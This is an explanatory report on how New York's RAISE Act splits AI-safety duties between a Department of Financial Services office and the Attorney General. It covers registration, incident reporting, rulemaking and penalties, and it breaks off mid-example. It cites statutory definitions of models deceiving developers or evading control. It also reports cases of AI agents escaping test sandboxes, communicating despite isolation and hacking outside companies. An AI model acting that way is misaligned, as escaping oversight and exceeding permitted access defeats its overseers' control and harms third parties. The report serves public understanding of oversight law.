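# How New York's RAISE Act divides duties between the Department of Financial Services and the Attorney General

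## What does the RAISE Act require, and why do two state bodies share it?

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is a New York State law that regulates companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose AI models. These companies must publish information about their models and report serious incidents to the state, and the largest companies must also publish their safety plans and register. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and a complete rewrite on 27 March 2026. According to the codified text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the rewritten Act forms Article 44-B of the state's General Business Law, sections 1420 to 1429, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

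A new office inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS) will register large developers, receive reports and write rules. The Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer, will be able to sue large developers that break the act's main duties.

In the findings that open the rewritten Act, which the New York State Senate publishes as bill A9449, legislators noted that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all developers give the public consistent and sufficient information. The Act requires the largest companies to publish these frameworks. It is mainly a disclosure law. No state body approves a model before release, and no provision bans releasing a model simply because it is dangerous, although a large developer must follow the limits in its own framework.

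### Whom the Act covers

Coverage depends first on computing power. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later training that modifies the model.

The act then divides frontier developers into two tiers by revenue. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells little can therefore train a frontier model and stay in the lower tier. The bill's sponsors had wanted a threshold based on computing cost. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) pointed out that this would have covered such start-ups, as well as companies in countries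 like China, where revenue tends to be lower.

The Act applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a California company that offers its model to New York customers very probably falls within the Act. Accredited New York colleges and universities are exempt when they do academic research, and so is the Empire AI consortium, a research computing project partly funded by the state.

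### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

Most of the duties depend on two definitions in section 1420. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

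- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information already public in much the same form and from lawful federal government activity. It also excludes harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage under section 1423.

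A critical safety incident is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

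Everything on this list except deception requires actual harm. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the Act doesn't require the developer to report it. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, September 2026) mentioned several cases in which developers' AI agents had broken out of supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. A developer would have to report an escape like that only if it involved the kind of deception described above, injured someone, or did damage on a catastrophic scale.

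### The main duties

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must:

- publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use;
- report a critical safety incident to the DFS office within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency.

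A large frontier developer must also:

- write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes in detail how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Section 1421 lists ten topics for it, among them danger thresholds, outside evaluators and the security of unreleased weights. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year and publishes any material change, with its justification, within 30 days;
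- add to each transparency report summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- send the DFS office an internal-use summary, normally every three months. This is a confidential summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company;
- file a disclosure statement with the DFS office, naming its offices, owners and contacts, renew it at least every two years, and pay an assessment, which is its share of the cost of administering the Act.

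The act also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about their compliance with their own frameworks. These prohibitions don't cover statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

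The 72-hour incident reporting rule applies to every frontier developer, not just large ones, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) correctly states. News reports often confuse the two tiers. Spangler, for instance, listed incident reporting among the duties of large developers.

### The two bodies

DFS regulates banks and insurers. Under Adrienne Harris, the superintendent who left in 2025, it adopted or amended 57 banking, insurance and financial services regulations, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Harris to Depart* (2025). Under the state's Financial Services Law, the governor appoints the superintendent with the consent of the state Senate. The Act places the new office inside DFS and has it report to the superintendent, so it is part of the governor's administration. The state has named it the Office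 of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), and it opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026.

Under the state constitution, voters elect the Attorney General at the same general election as the governor, so the governor does not choose who holds the post. Under the state's Executive Law, the office conducts lawsuits on the state's behalf. On 17 November 2026, the current Attorney General, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) unit to handle AI cases.

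### How the division arose

The bill that the legislature passed, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, gave DFS no role. Its drafts show some uncertainty about who should receive developers' reports. An earlier draft, print A of Senate bill S6953 on the New York State Senate website, would have required developers to report safety incidents only to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which would have given the reports to the Attorney General on request.

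The final print of the bill made the Attorney General a direct recipient of developers' incident reports and safety plans. The Senate passed the bill on 12 June 2025 (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*), and the Assembly passed it the same day. Under this original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a large developer had 72 hours to disclose a safety incident to both the Attorney General and the Homeland Security division. It also had to send both of them a redacted copy of its safety plan and, on request, show them a nearly complete one.

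The original version was also stricter in substance. It barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model's weights counted as a safety incident even if no one was hurt, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Attorney General could seek court orders to stop violations and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but no one had the power to write rules.

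Hochul received the bill in December 2025 and would not sign it as it stood. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that a New York governor can sign such a bill in return for the legislature's promise to pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, with the agreed changes. According to Route Fifty, Hochul first proposed replacing the whole text with a near copy of California's AI safety law, and the talks initially seemed to stall. The legislators then won back several points, including a 72-hour deadline instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed. They lost the ban on deploying unsafe models and the threshold based on computing cost.

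The DFS office seems to have come from the legislators' side of this bargain. California's law has no office with the same powers, and Gounardes cited the DFS office as one way New York had gone further.

Hochul gave her reasons in Approval Memorandum 76, which the bill-tracking service BillTrack50 dates to 19 December 2025. Her central complaint, quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, was that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She described the agreed changes as clarifications, and mentioned standardized criteria for the published frameworks and the 72-hour reporting rule. A lack of specificity may explain why the Act now lists ten topics for a framework, but it hardly explains a tenfold cut in the maximum penalties. Berman and Oberfield, who are lawyers in private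 practice, attributed the cut to the governor's own bargaining and described heavy pressure on her from technology companies.

Legislators introduced the chapter amendment in January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, chapter 96 of the laws of 2026, repealed the original Article 44-B and replaced it with a new one.

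| | Original version | Version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General and Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | DFS office |
| Who writes rules | Nobody | DFS office |
| Who penalizes | Attorney General, by lawsuit | Attorney General, by lawsuit, for the main violations; DFS office, after a hearing, for failures to register truthfully or to pay |
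| Maximum penalties | $10 million for a first violation, $30 million for a later one | By lawsuit: $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one. By the DFS office: $1,000 a day, plus any assessments owed |

Much of the commentary on the Act needs checking against the final wording because it was written between the two signings, when the enacted text differed from the version everyone expected. Berman and Oberfield wrote that the Act would become enforceable 90 days after the December signing, which was correct for the original version. Those 90 days ended on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed the amendment that moved the date. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) already gave the January 2027 date, but also reported that developers would be liable for cyberattacks and other destructive events that their systems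 enable. The final text contains no such liability. It penalizes developers for failing to publish, report, register, pay, tell the truth or follow their own frameworks.

Other errors concern how the law divides duties. The sponsors wrote in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that the new office would "enforce the law", but most of the enforcement belongs to the Attorney General. MultiState wrote that DFS would receive developers' safety reports in place of the Attorney General. This is true of incident reports and internal-use summaries, but a large developer only has to publish its framework on its website. Section 1429 leaves it to the DFS office to consider whether developers should also send the office a copy.

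### Why the Department of Financial Services?

State officials have said very little about why a financial regulator should oversee AI developers. The governor's press release, as quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), described the office's purpose as transparency about frontier models, which an office elsewhere in state government could also pursue. The only direct explanation comes from unnamed state officials, who said in a news report, *What rules has New York placed on AI* (2025), that the choice builds on the department's experience regulating complex, high-risk industries. Kaitlin Asrow, then the acting superintendent, added that DFS had already helped shape the responsible use of AI in financial services.

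The department has real experience, though most of it is not closely related to the subject of the Act. Three days before the signing, the New York Department of Financial Services (2025) told an Assembly hearing about its work on AI in the industries it regulates, including its concerns about bias, data privacy and cybersecurity. The nearest precedent is perhaps virtual currency, where the department also had to supervise young companies with an unfamiliar technology. In other testimony, the department's head described tripling the virtual-currency staff, issuing 11 pieces of guidance and collecting more than $200 million through enforcement.

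Those companies still handled other people's money. The RAISE Act extends the department's authority to large AI developers that have nothing to do with finance, as the law firm Alston & Bird observed. The risks in question are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. DFS can still draw on its experience of supervising an industry, such as keeping a register and writing rules. That experience may have counted in its favor in December 2025, but nobody involved has said so.

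## What does the Department of Financial Services do?

A large frontier developer first deals with the DFS office when it registers. Section 1428, in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars it from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its assessment. The office then receives the developer's reports and can write rules that add to the reporting requirements.

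### Registration

Registration is not a license. A licensing authority can usually turn down an applicant it considers unfit, but section 1428 gives the office no grounds for rejecting a developer. One that files a complete and truthful statement and pays its share may carry on. The office does choose the form of the statement, and it can ask for more than the section lists. At a minimum, the developer must give:

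- its identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its principal place of business and of each office in New York State;
- its major owners;
- the names and contact details of three people, the first of whom receives inquiries about the Act from the office and other government bodies.

The rule on owners depends on whether the developer, or its ultimate parent company, is private or publicly traded. A private company must list on the statement everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of the developer, or did at any time in the previous five years. A beneficial owner is the person or firm that really holds the stake, whatever name is on the share register. A publicly traded company must list only beneficial owners of 50% or more. Many listed companies have no owner that large, so they will have nobody to name. Federal securities law already requires holders of more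 than 5% of a listed company to disclose their stakes, which may explain the lighter rule.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the frontier model changes owners or the information in the statement changes materially. A funding round that brings in a new 5% owner probably counts as a material change, so a private developer that raises money often may rarely reach the two-year limit.

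The first deadline, 1 January 2027, could be awkward for a company near the revenue threshold. The threshold applies to revenue in the preceding calendar year, 2026, which ends the day before the deadline. The company may not have closed its books by then, and section 1428 has no grace period.

The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed disclosure statements, without their contact details. It is unclear whether the list will also show their owners. The Act exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests, but not disclosure statements, so a journalist might be able to obtain the ownership information through a records request, unless a general exception in the records law applies.

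DFS also charges large frontier developers pro rata shares of all the direct and indirect costs of administering the Act. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although the office will handle their incident reports too. Section 1428 contains no formula for a pro rata share, and the choice of formula could greatly change how much each developer pays. Suppose the costs came to $6 million and only two developers had registered, one with $1 billion in revenue and the other with $29 billion. Equal shares would be $3 million each, while shares based on revenue would be $200,000 and $5.8 million.

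### Incident reports

Section 1422 (New York State Senate, *Reporting*, 2026) requires the office to set up a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents. A report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as one, a short description, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model.

A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after discovering it. If someone steals a model's weights and causes an injury in March, but the developer has no reason to suspect this until June, the deadline falls in June. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, so the first version can be brief.

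The separate 24-hour warning about imminent danger can go to the police or another appropriate authority rather than DFS. Suppose that at noon on a Monday a company realizes it has lost control of a model, which has injured one person and may soon injure others. It has until noon on Tuesday to warn the authority and until noon on Thursday to report to the DFS office. The 72-hour rule is "subject to" the 24-hour one, so a developer might argue that the warning replaces the report. Given the law's design, that reading seems weak to me, because the police need the warning to protect people and the office needs the report for its own review.

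Members of the public may find the form harder to complete because they often cannot know whether an incident involved internal use or why it meets the legal definition. The office must review every report from a developer but may choose whether to review a report from the public.

### Internal-use summaries and confidentiality

Developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards (Narayan, 2026, *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*). In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, most of which ran on an unreleased research model. It had turned off safeguards that would normally block risky activity. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company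 that hosts AI models.

The internal-use summary is the main way the state can learn about such risks before they cause harm. Developers send it quarterly unless they ask for another reasonable schedule and the office agrees. Its value will depend heavily on the developer. The company only has to summarize the risk assessments it has made, so one that assesses its internal models superficially will have little to send.

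The office must take reasonable precautions to restrict these summaries to authorized staff. Section 1422 also exempts the summaries and incident reports from New York's Freedom of Information Law, which lets the public request government records. The exemption for the summaries appears to cite the wrong section, since it refers to reports made under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably still apply the exemption, because section 1422 also requires a confidential channel for submitting them.

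Confidentiality may make developers more candid, and it could keep details in incident reports from helping attackers. But it also prevents outsiders from checking how the office responds to a particular incident. *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a Bot Mutiny blog post, made this secrecy its main point.

The office may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, including the Attorney General. Narayan proposed that New York share safety reports confidentially with other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Section 1422 seems to allow this, since it does not limit the recipients to New York agencies. However, it exempts the reports only from New York's records law, so another state's law would determine whether the public there could obtain a shared report.

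### Rules

Section 1429, in the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), lets the office adopt rules as needed to implement the Act. The office may also consider further reporting or publication requirements if it finds they would promote safety and transparency. The section's examples include information about what happened after a critical safety incident and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office, which the Act does not require.

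Section 1429 authorizes the office to "adopt" implementing rules but only to "consider" additional requirements, so a developer could argue that the office cannot impose those requirements. That reading would leave the power to consider them with almost no effect, so a court may well decide that the office can impose them. Even then, the additional requirements must concern reporting or publication. The office could demand more information about a dangerous model, but the section would give it little support for a rule banning the model's release.

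Section 1422 adds a narrower power, which could spare developers from following two sets of incident-reporting rules. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to New York's reporting rules if two conditions hold:

- its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to New York's, or stricter;
- its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

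The federal standard need not require any report to New York. A developer that declares to the office that it will use the standard complies with New York's incident-reporting duties, including the 24-hour one, to the extent that it meets the standard. It must still send the office copies of its federal incident reports at the same time as it sends them to federal authorities. A developer that fails to meet the federal standard violates the RAISE Act. The office must withdraw the designation if the standard stops meeting the conditions. None of this affects registration or internal-use summaries.

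### The annual report

From 1 January 2028, the office must produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report also covers other information and developments relevant to the Act, and any changes to the law the office recommends. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or public safety or national security.

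Section 1422 requires the office to send this report to the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house of the legislature, and the senior members of two legislative committees. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) called it a public report, but the section does not require the office to publish it, though the office may well do so.

The office may have to leave most of the detail out of its incident data, because so few companies train frontier models that even a short description of an incident might reveal which developer was involved. The figures will also omit any reports from the public that the office chose not to review.

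### The office's own penalties

The office can penalize a developer without going to court. Under Section 1428, it can do so after notice and a hearing if the developer operates without a current disclosure statement, submits false information in one, or fails to pay an assessment on time. The penalty is $1,000 for each day that the developer fails to file the statement or correct the false information, plus an amount equal to any assessments owed.

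A developer that should have registered by 1 January 2027 but files on 1 April would be 90 days late. The office could fine it $90,000 and add any assessment owed. A year's delay would cost $365,000, or about 0.07% of the revenue of a company just above the $500 million threshold. For companies of this size, the fine alone is a weak deterrent. They may care more about operating unlawfully and being absent from a public list that includes their competitors.

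Late payment carries an even weaker penalty. The daily fine applies to missing or false statements, so a company that registers properly but doesn't pay faces only the "amount equal to the assessments owed". That phrase could mean the original debt, in which case the company loses nothing by waiting for the hearing, or a further sum on top of the debt, in which case it pays double. A rule could settle which meaning applies.

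Summaries of the Act often omit these penalties. Bot Mutiny listed only those that the Attorney General can seek. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reported the registration deadline alongside fines of $1 million and $3 million, which are the maximums the Attorney General can seek in a lawsuit. The law firm Davis Polk correctly noted that the Department's office would enforce certain provisions itself.

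### No express power to inspect

Sections 1422, 1428 and 1429 give the office no express power to inspect a developer, such as by entering its premises, demanding internal documents, questioning employees or testing a model. A developer must name someone to receive the office's inquiries, but section 1428 does not require that person to answer them. If an incident report looks incomplete, the office can ask for more information, but the developer decides whether to amend the report.

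DFS might be able to use its general powers under the Financial Services Law instead. It is unclear whether those powers extend to AI developers, because the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law and most of these companies are not financial businesses. The office could also narrow the gap with a rule requiring developers to provide specific information after an incident. A rule letting inspectors into a developer's offices would be harder to defend as a reporting requirement.

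A proposed second law would address this more directly. *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that it would give regulators more authority to scrutinize how companies develop models and would require independent, state-licensed audits. The law could also limit the computing resources AI companies use.

### Progress by November 2026

Hochul announced the office's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026. As deputy director, Gilman will oversee the Act's implementation. Spangler described him as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham Law School and previously led compliance at Theta Lake, a California AI security company. His background suits an office that will mostly handle filings and rules, though judging developers' risk assessments will also require technical staff. WRFA reported that DFS employees with expertise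 in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the Act, and that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months. The state's Office of Information Technology Services and its Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services were also helping.

Developers could begin to register on 10 November, when the registration portal opened, but they were not yet required to. Spangler had written in September that the state would start requiring registration in November. Chip Dispatch named OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must register. According to Bot Mutiny, the state had not named any company that the Act covers, the portal was behind a login, and no registrations were public as of 12 November. The office's duty to publish a list of filers begins when the Act takes effect.

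Neither WRFA's report in September nor Bot Mutiny's in November mentioned any proposed rules or the size of the assessment. A proposed rule would appear in the State Register, a weekly publication where New York agencies announce new rules.

On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the state university system (SUNY). Chip Dispatch reported that the center has $55 million in backing. SUNY had earlier described it as an academic hub for technical research into the safety, security and transparency of AI. The governor's office also gave it the job of independently testing frontier AI systems and training safety experts, according to Spangler (2026) in *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*. Its researchers will examine whether systems are secure, whether people can manipulate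 them and whether they can produce dangerous results, CBS News reported in *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research*.

The center could supply technical knowledge that the DFS office needs, especially for reviewing frontier AI frameworks. Its researchers could test a model and compare the results with the developer's published claims. But sections 1422, 1428 and 1429 do not mention the center or require the office to review frameworks. They also give the center no right of access to unreleased models, so it would need the developer's consent to test them.

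## What can the Attorney General penalize?

The DFS office can fine developers only over registration and assessments. The Attorney General has to go to court to penalize a breach of the Act's main duties. Section 1427, in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), allows a lawsuit against a large frontier developer on four grounds. A developer that loses pays a civil penalty to the state rather than to anyone it harmed.

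### The four grounds

The Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to publish or transmit a compliant document required by the Act, such as a frontier AI framework, a transparency report or an internal-use summary. A developer can therefore publish a document and still break the law. For example, if a company's framework covers nine of the ten required topics but leaves out how it secures unreleased model weights, the Attorney General could sue over the missing topic. The Attorney General would have a harder case if the framework covered that topic vaguely. The framework must describe the developer's practices "in detail", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, and a court would have to decide how much detail is enough.

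The DFS office could expand this ground for penalties through its rules. If it requires developers to send it their frameworks, a developer that doesn't send one has probably failed to transmit a document required under the Act.

The Attorney General can also penalize a developer for false or misleading statements. Suppose a chief executive tells a newspaper that an outside laboratory found no weapons risk in a new model, when the laboratory had warned of one. The company could face a penalty even though the claim appeared in an interview rather than an official document. The original version, bill S6953-B on the New York State Senate website, covered only statements that the developer knowingly made in or about the documents the bill required, but the final text drops both limits.

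In exchange, developers gained a defense for their statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a company announces after thorough testing that its model cannot help anyone make a pathogen, the defense should protect it even if a researcher later finds a way around the safeguards. If the chief executive believed the claim but never looked at the test results, the statement was honest but probably not reasonable. Section 1421 doesn't specify who has to prove good faith. The defense applies only to statements, so it doesn't protect a company that honestly forgets to send an internal-use summary, although a court might set a lower penalty.

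The Attorney General can also sue when a developer fails to report a critical safety incident as section 1422 requires. Suppose a security team confirms at noon on 3 March that a model has injured someone after escaping the company's control, but the company waits until 20 March to report it so that it can finish its own investigation first. The report was due by noon on 6 March, because a reasonable belief is enough to start the 72 hours, even without a formal conclusion. The company could still argue that the event never met the definition of a critical safety incident. This argument may come up often in cases of deception by a model, where the developer must judge whether the behavior shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

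The last ground for a penalty is failing to follow one's own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks before release. A competitor launches a rival product, and the company releases its model before the tests are finished. The Act doesn't prohibit the release itself, but the Attorney General could sue because the company broke its promise.

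Since developers write their own frameworks, they have a reason to promise little. A developer could also loosen a promise shortly before breaking it. Section 1421 allows 30 days to publish a material change, so a developer might change its framework, release a model the next day and publish the change weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the developer was still bound by the published framework. Section 1421 can be read either way.

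Some duties don't clearly fall under any of the four grounds. A large developer must review its framework every year and keep the full text of redacted documents for five years. If it skips the review or deletes the text, it hasn't necessarily failed to publish, transmit or report anything. The Attorney General might still have a case if the developer promised in its framework to do these things.

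### How much could a developer pay?

The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with no minimum. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, but section 1427 doesn't list any factors for judging severity. A court would probably consider how long the violation lasted, whether it was deliberate and how much danger it created.

Instead of suing, the Attorney General may accept a company's written promise to stop breaking the law under Executive Law section 63 (New York State Senate, *General duties*, 2025). If the company breaks that promise, the breach counts as proof of a violation in a later lawsuit unless the company can rebut it.

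Section 1427 has no rule for counting violations. Suppose a developer fails to send an internal-use summary in April and breaks its framework in September. If "subsequent" means later, the maximum penalty is $4 million: $1 million for April and $3 million for September. The developer could argue that a violation is subsequent only if a court has already penalized the developer for an earlier one. Both failures would then count as first violations, and the maximum would be $2 million.

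The difference between the two readings grows with the number of failures. Four missed summaries could cost up to $10 million on the first reading and $4 million on the second. If a court treated them as one continuing failure, the maximum would be $1 million. The Attorney General would probably struggle to count each day of delay as a separate violation, because section 1428 sets a daily penalty for the DFS office to impose and section 1427 has no daily penalty.

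### Would the penalties deter anyone?

For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalties of $1 million and $3 million equal about 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, which takes in $1 million in less than an hour, they equal 0.01% and 0.03%.

These penalties would probably matter little to a large developer. Delaying an important model by a month to finish safety tests could cost far more than $3 million. The original maximums were ten times higher, but even $30 million would be only 0.3% of $10 billion. New York is still stricter than California, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

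However, most of the duties cost little to perform, and the major developers already publish frameworks voluntarily. A company has little reason to risk even a small penalty and a public lawsuit to avoid writing a document it would probably write anyway. A lawsuit could also expose internal emails and worry customers and investors. The penalties are therefore more likely to make companies complete paperwork than keep framework promises that would delay a valuable product. Incident reports fall in between, since filing one costs little but may reveal something embarrassing.

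### Smaller developers and private lawsuits

All four grounds apply only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers also have reporting and honesty duties, but section 1427 sets no penalty for breaking them, and the DFS office's own penalties don't apply to these developers either. A start-up with $200 million in revenue would therefore face no penalty under the Act for hiding an incident in which its model injured someone.

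Private parties cannot sue under the Act, even if a company never publishes its framework. Someone injured by a model could still sue under ordinary injury law, because section 1424, in the New York State Senate's *Duties and obligations* (2026), preserves existing rights and remedies. In such a case, section 1427 expressly leaves the developer free to argue that someone else caused the harm.

### Could other laws fill the gaps?

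Section 1427 mentions only civil penalties. The original version let the Attorney General seek "injunctive or declaratory relief", meaning a court order to do or stop something, or a ruling on what the law requires. Other parts of the General Business Law allow a wider range of remedies. Section 1547, for example, lets the Attorney General seek court orders, damages and the return of profits as well as penalties, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1547*. Under the RAISE Act alone, a company might keep breaking its framework and paying the penalties.

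Two older laws could help the Attorney General. No court has applied either to the RAISE Act, which is not yet in force, so the following is inferred from their wording.

Executive Law section 63(12) covers businesses that engage in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. The Attorney General can subpoena evidence and ask a court to stop the conduct and order restitution and damages. Section 63(12) applies to "any person", so a small developer that repeatedly failed to report incidents might face a court order even though section 1427 sets no penalty for it.

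The main obstacle is the need to show repeated conduct. In *State v. Mohawk Arms Inc* (1975), the New York Supreme Court dismissed a case in which the Attorney General relied on a single transaction involving a German helmet. Another decision, in the legal database Counsel Stack, held that one misleading advertisement is not enough but that repeated false advertising can be. A single hidden incident, however serious, might therefore fall outside section 63(12).

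A developer could also argue that the legislature deliberately left court orders out of the RAISE Act. Another article of the General Business Law, on the New York State Senate website, expressly treats repeated violations as persistent illegality under section 63(12), but the RAISE Act has no such clause. The Attorney General could respond that, under section 1424, the Act does not limit remedies in existing law. The Attorney General's argument seems stronger, because section 63(12) was already available when the legislature wrote section 1424.

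New York's highest court may soon clarify how far section 63(12) reaches. It is considering Donald Trump's appeal in a civil business fraud case, and attorneys general from 17 states have urged it to reject the appeal (Simpson, 2026, *17 State Attorneys General Urge NY Court to Uphold Business Fraud Suit*). Their brief defends the power to pursue fraud even in private deals between sophisticated parties (California Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Joins Amicus Brief Supporting State's Right to Seek Accountability*). AI developers sell to many large businesses, so a ruling against the state on this point could make it harder to use section 63(12) against developers.

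The state's consumer-protection law, Section 349, would be more useful against a single false statement. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), it has covered unfair and abusive business practices as well as deceptive ones since 17 February 2026. The Attorney General can seek an order to stop the practice and return customers' money, even if the practice is not aimed at consumers. National Law Review noted that one instance can be enough. Section 349 has no revenue threshold, so it could apply to a small developer that lies about the safety of its model.

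The Attorney General can also seek up to $5,000 for each violation of the consumer-protection law, under the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023). If a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation, 1,000 customers would bring the maximum to $5 million, more than the RAISE Act allows for any single violation. The Attorney General must normally give the company five business days to respond before suing, according to the law firm Venable's alert *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement-Driven Regulation*. Compliance with federal rules on the same practice is a complete defense.

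Section 349 also lets private parties sue over deceptive practices. A customer who suffers a loss because of a deceptive safety claim can seek an order to stop the deception and either actual damages or $50, whichever is greater. Only the Attorney General can sue over practices that are unfair or abusive but not deceptive.

The consumer-protection law applies more clearly to lies than to secrecy. A developer that fails to report an incident to the DFS office has not necessarily deceived a customer. The Attorney General could argue that the failure to report was unfair, but would have to show that it caused or was likely to cause substantial injury. Neither law offers a reliable remedy against a small developer that hides one incident.

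### The ASSET unit

The Attorney General's new ASSET unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act. It will also work on consumer privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The unit will propose new policies and give technical help to investigations elsewhere in the office. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel for the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the unit.

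The unit will sit within that division and work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, the local news report *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026) added. The same report listed other laws that the office can use against AI-related harms. They cover:

- unsafe chatbot features for children, under a law that takes effect in June 2027;
- chatbots that do not disclose that they are not human;
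- the harmful distribution of intimate images, including AI-generated ones;
- advertisements that use AI in place of human performers without disclosing it;
- data security and deceptive business practices.

StateScoop also mentioned a law that requires chatbots to make reasonable efforts to identify and respond to users' suicidal thoughts. Many of these laws concern products that millions of people use and may produce a steady flow of complaints, whereas the RAISE Act covers only a few companies. The office was still building the team in mid-November, and neither report gave its planned size or said how many people would work on the RAISE Act.

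## How do the two bodies' powers fit together, and what have commentators said?

The Attorney General will enforce most of the Act, but developers send their confidential reports to the DFS office. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) connects the two in one sentence, under which the office "shall consider" sending incident reports and internal-use summaries to the Attorney General, "as appropriate". The office must therefore think about sharing each report, but it may decide not to.

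No court has interpreted the Act, so the answers below to disputed questions are readings of the text.

### One late report, step by step

Suppose a large developer learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027 that it lost control of a model, which injured a warehouse worker. The danger has passed, so the 24-hour warning doesn't apply. The developer must report to the DFS office by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Its lawyers argue over the wording, and it files on Saturday morning, two days late.

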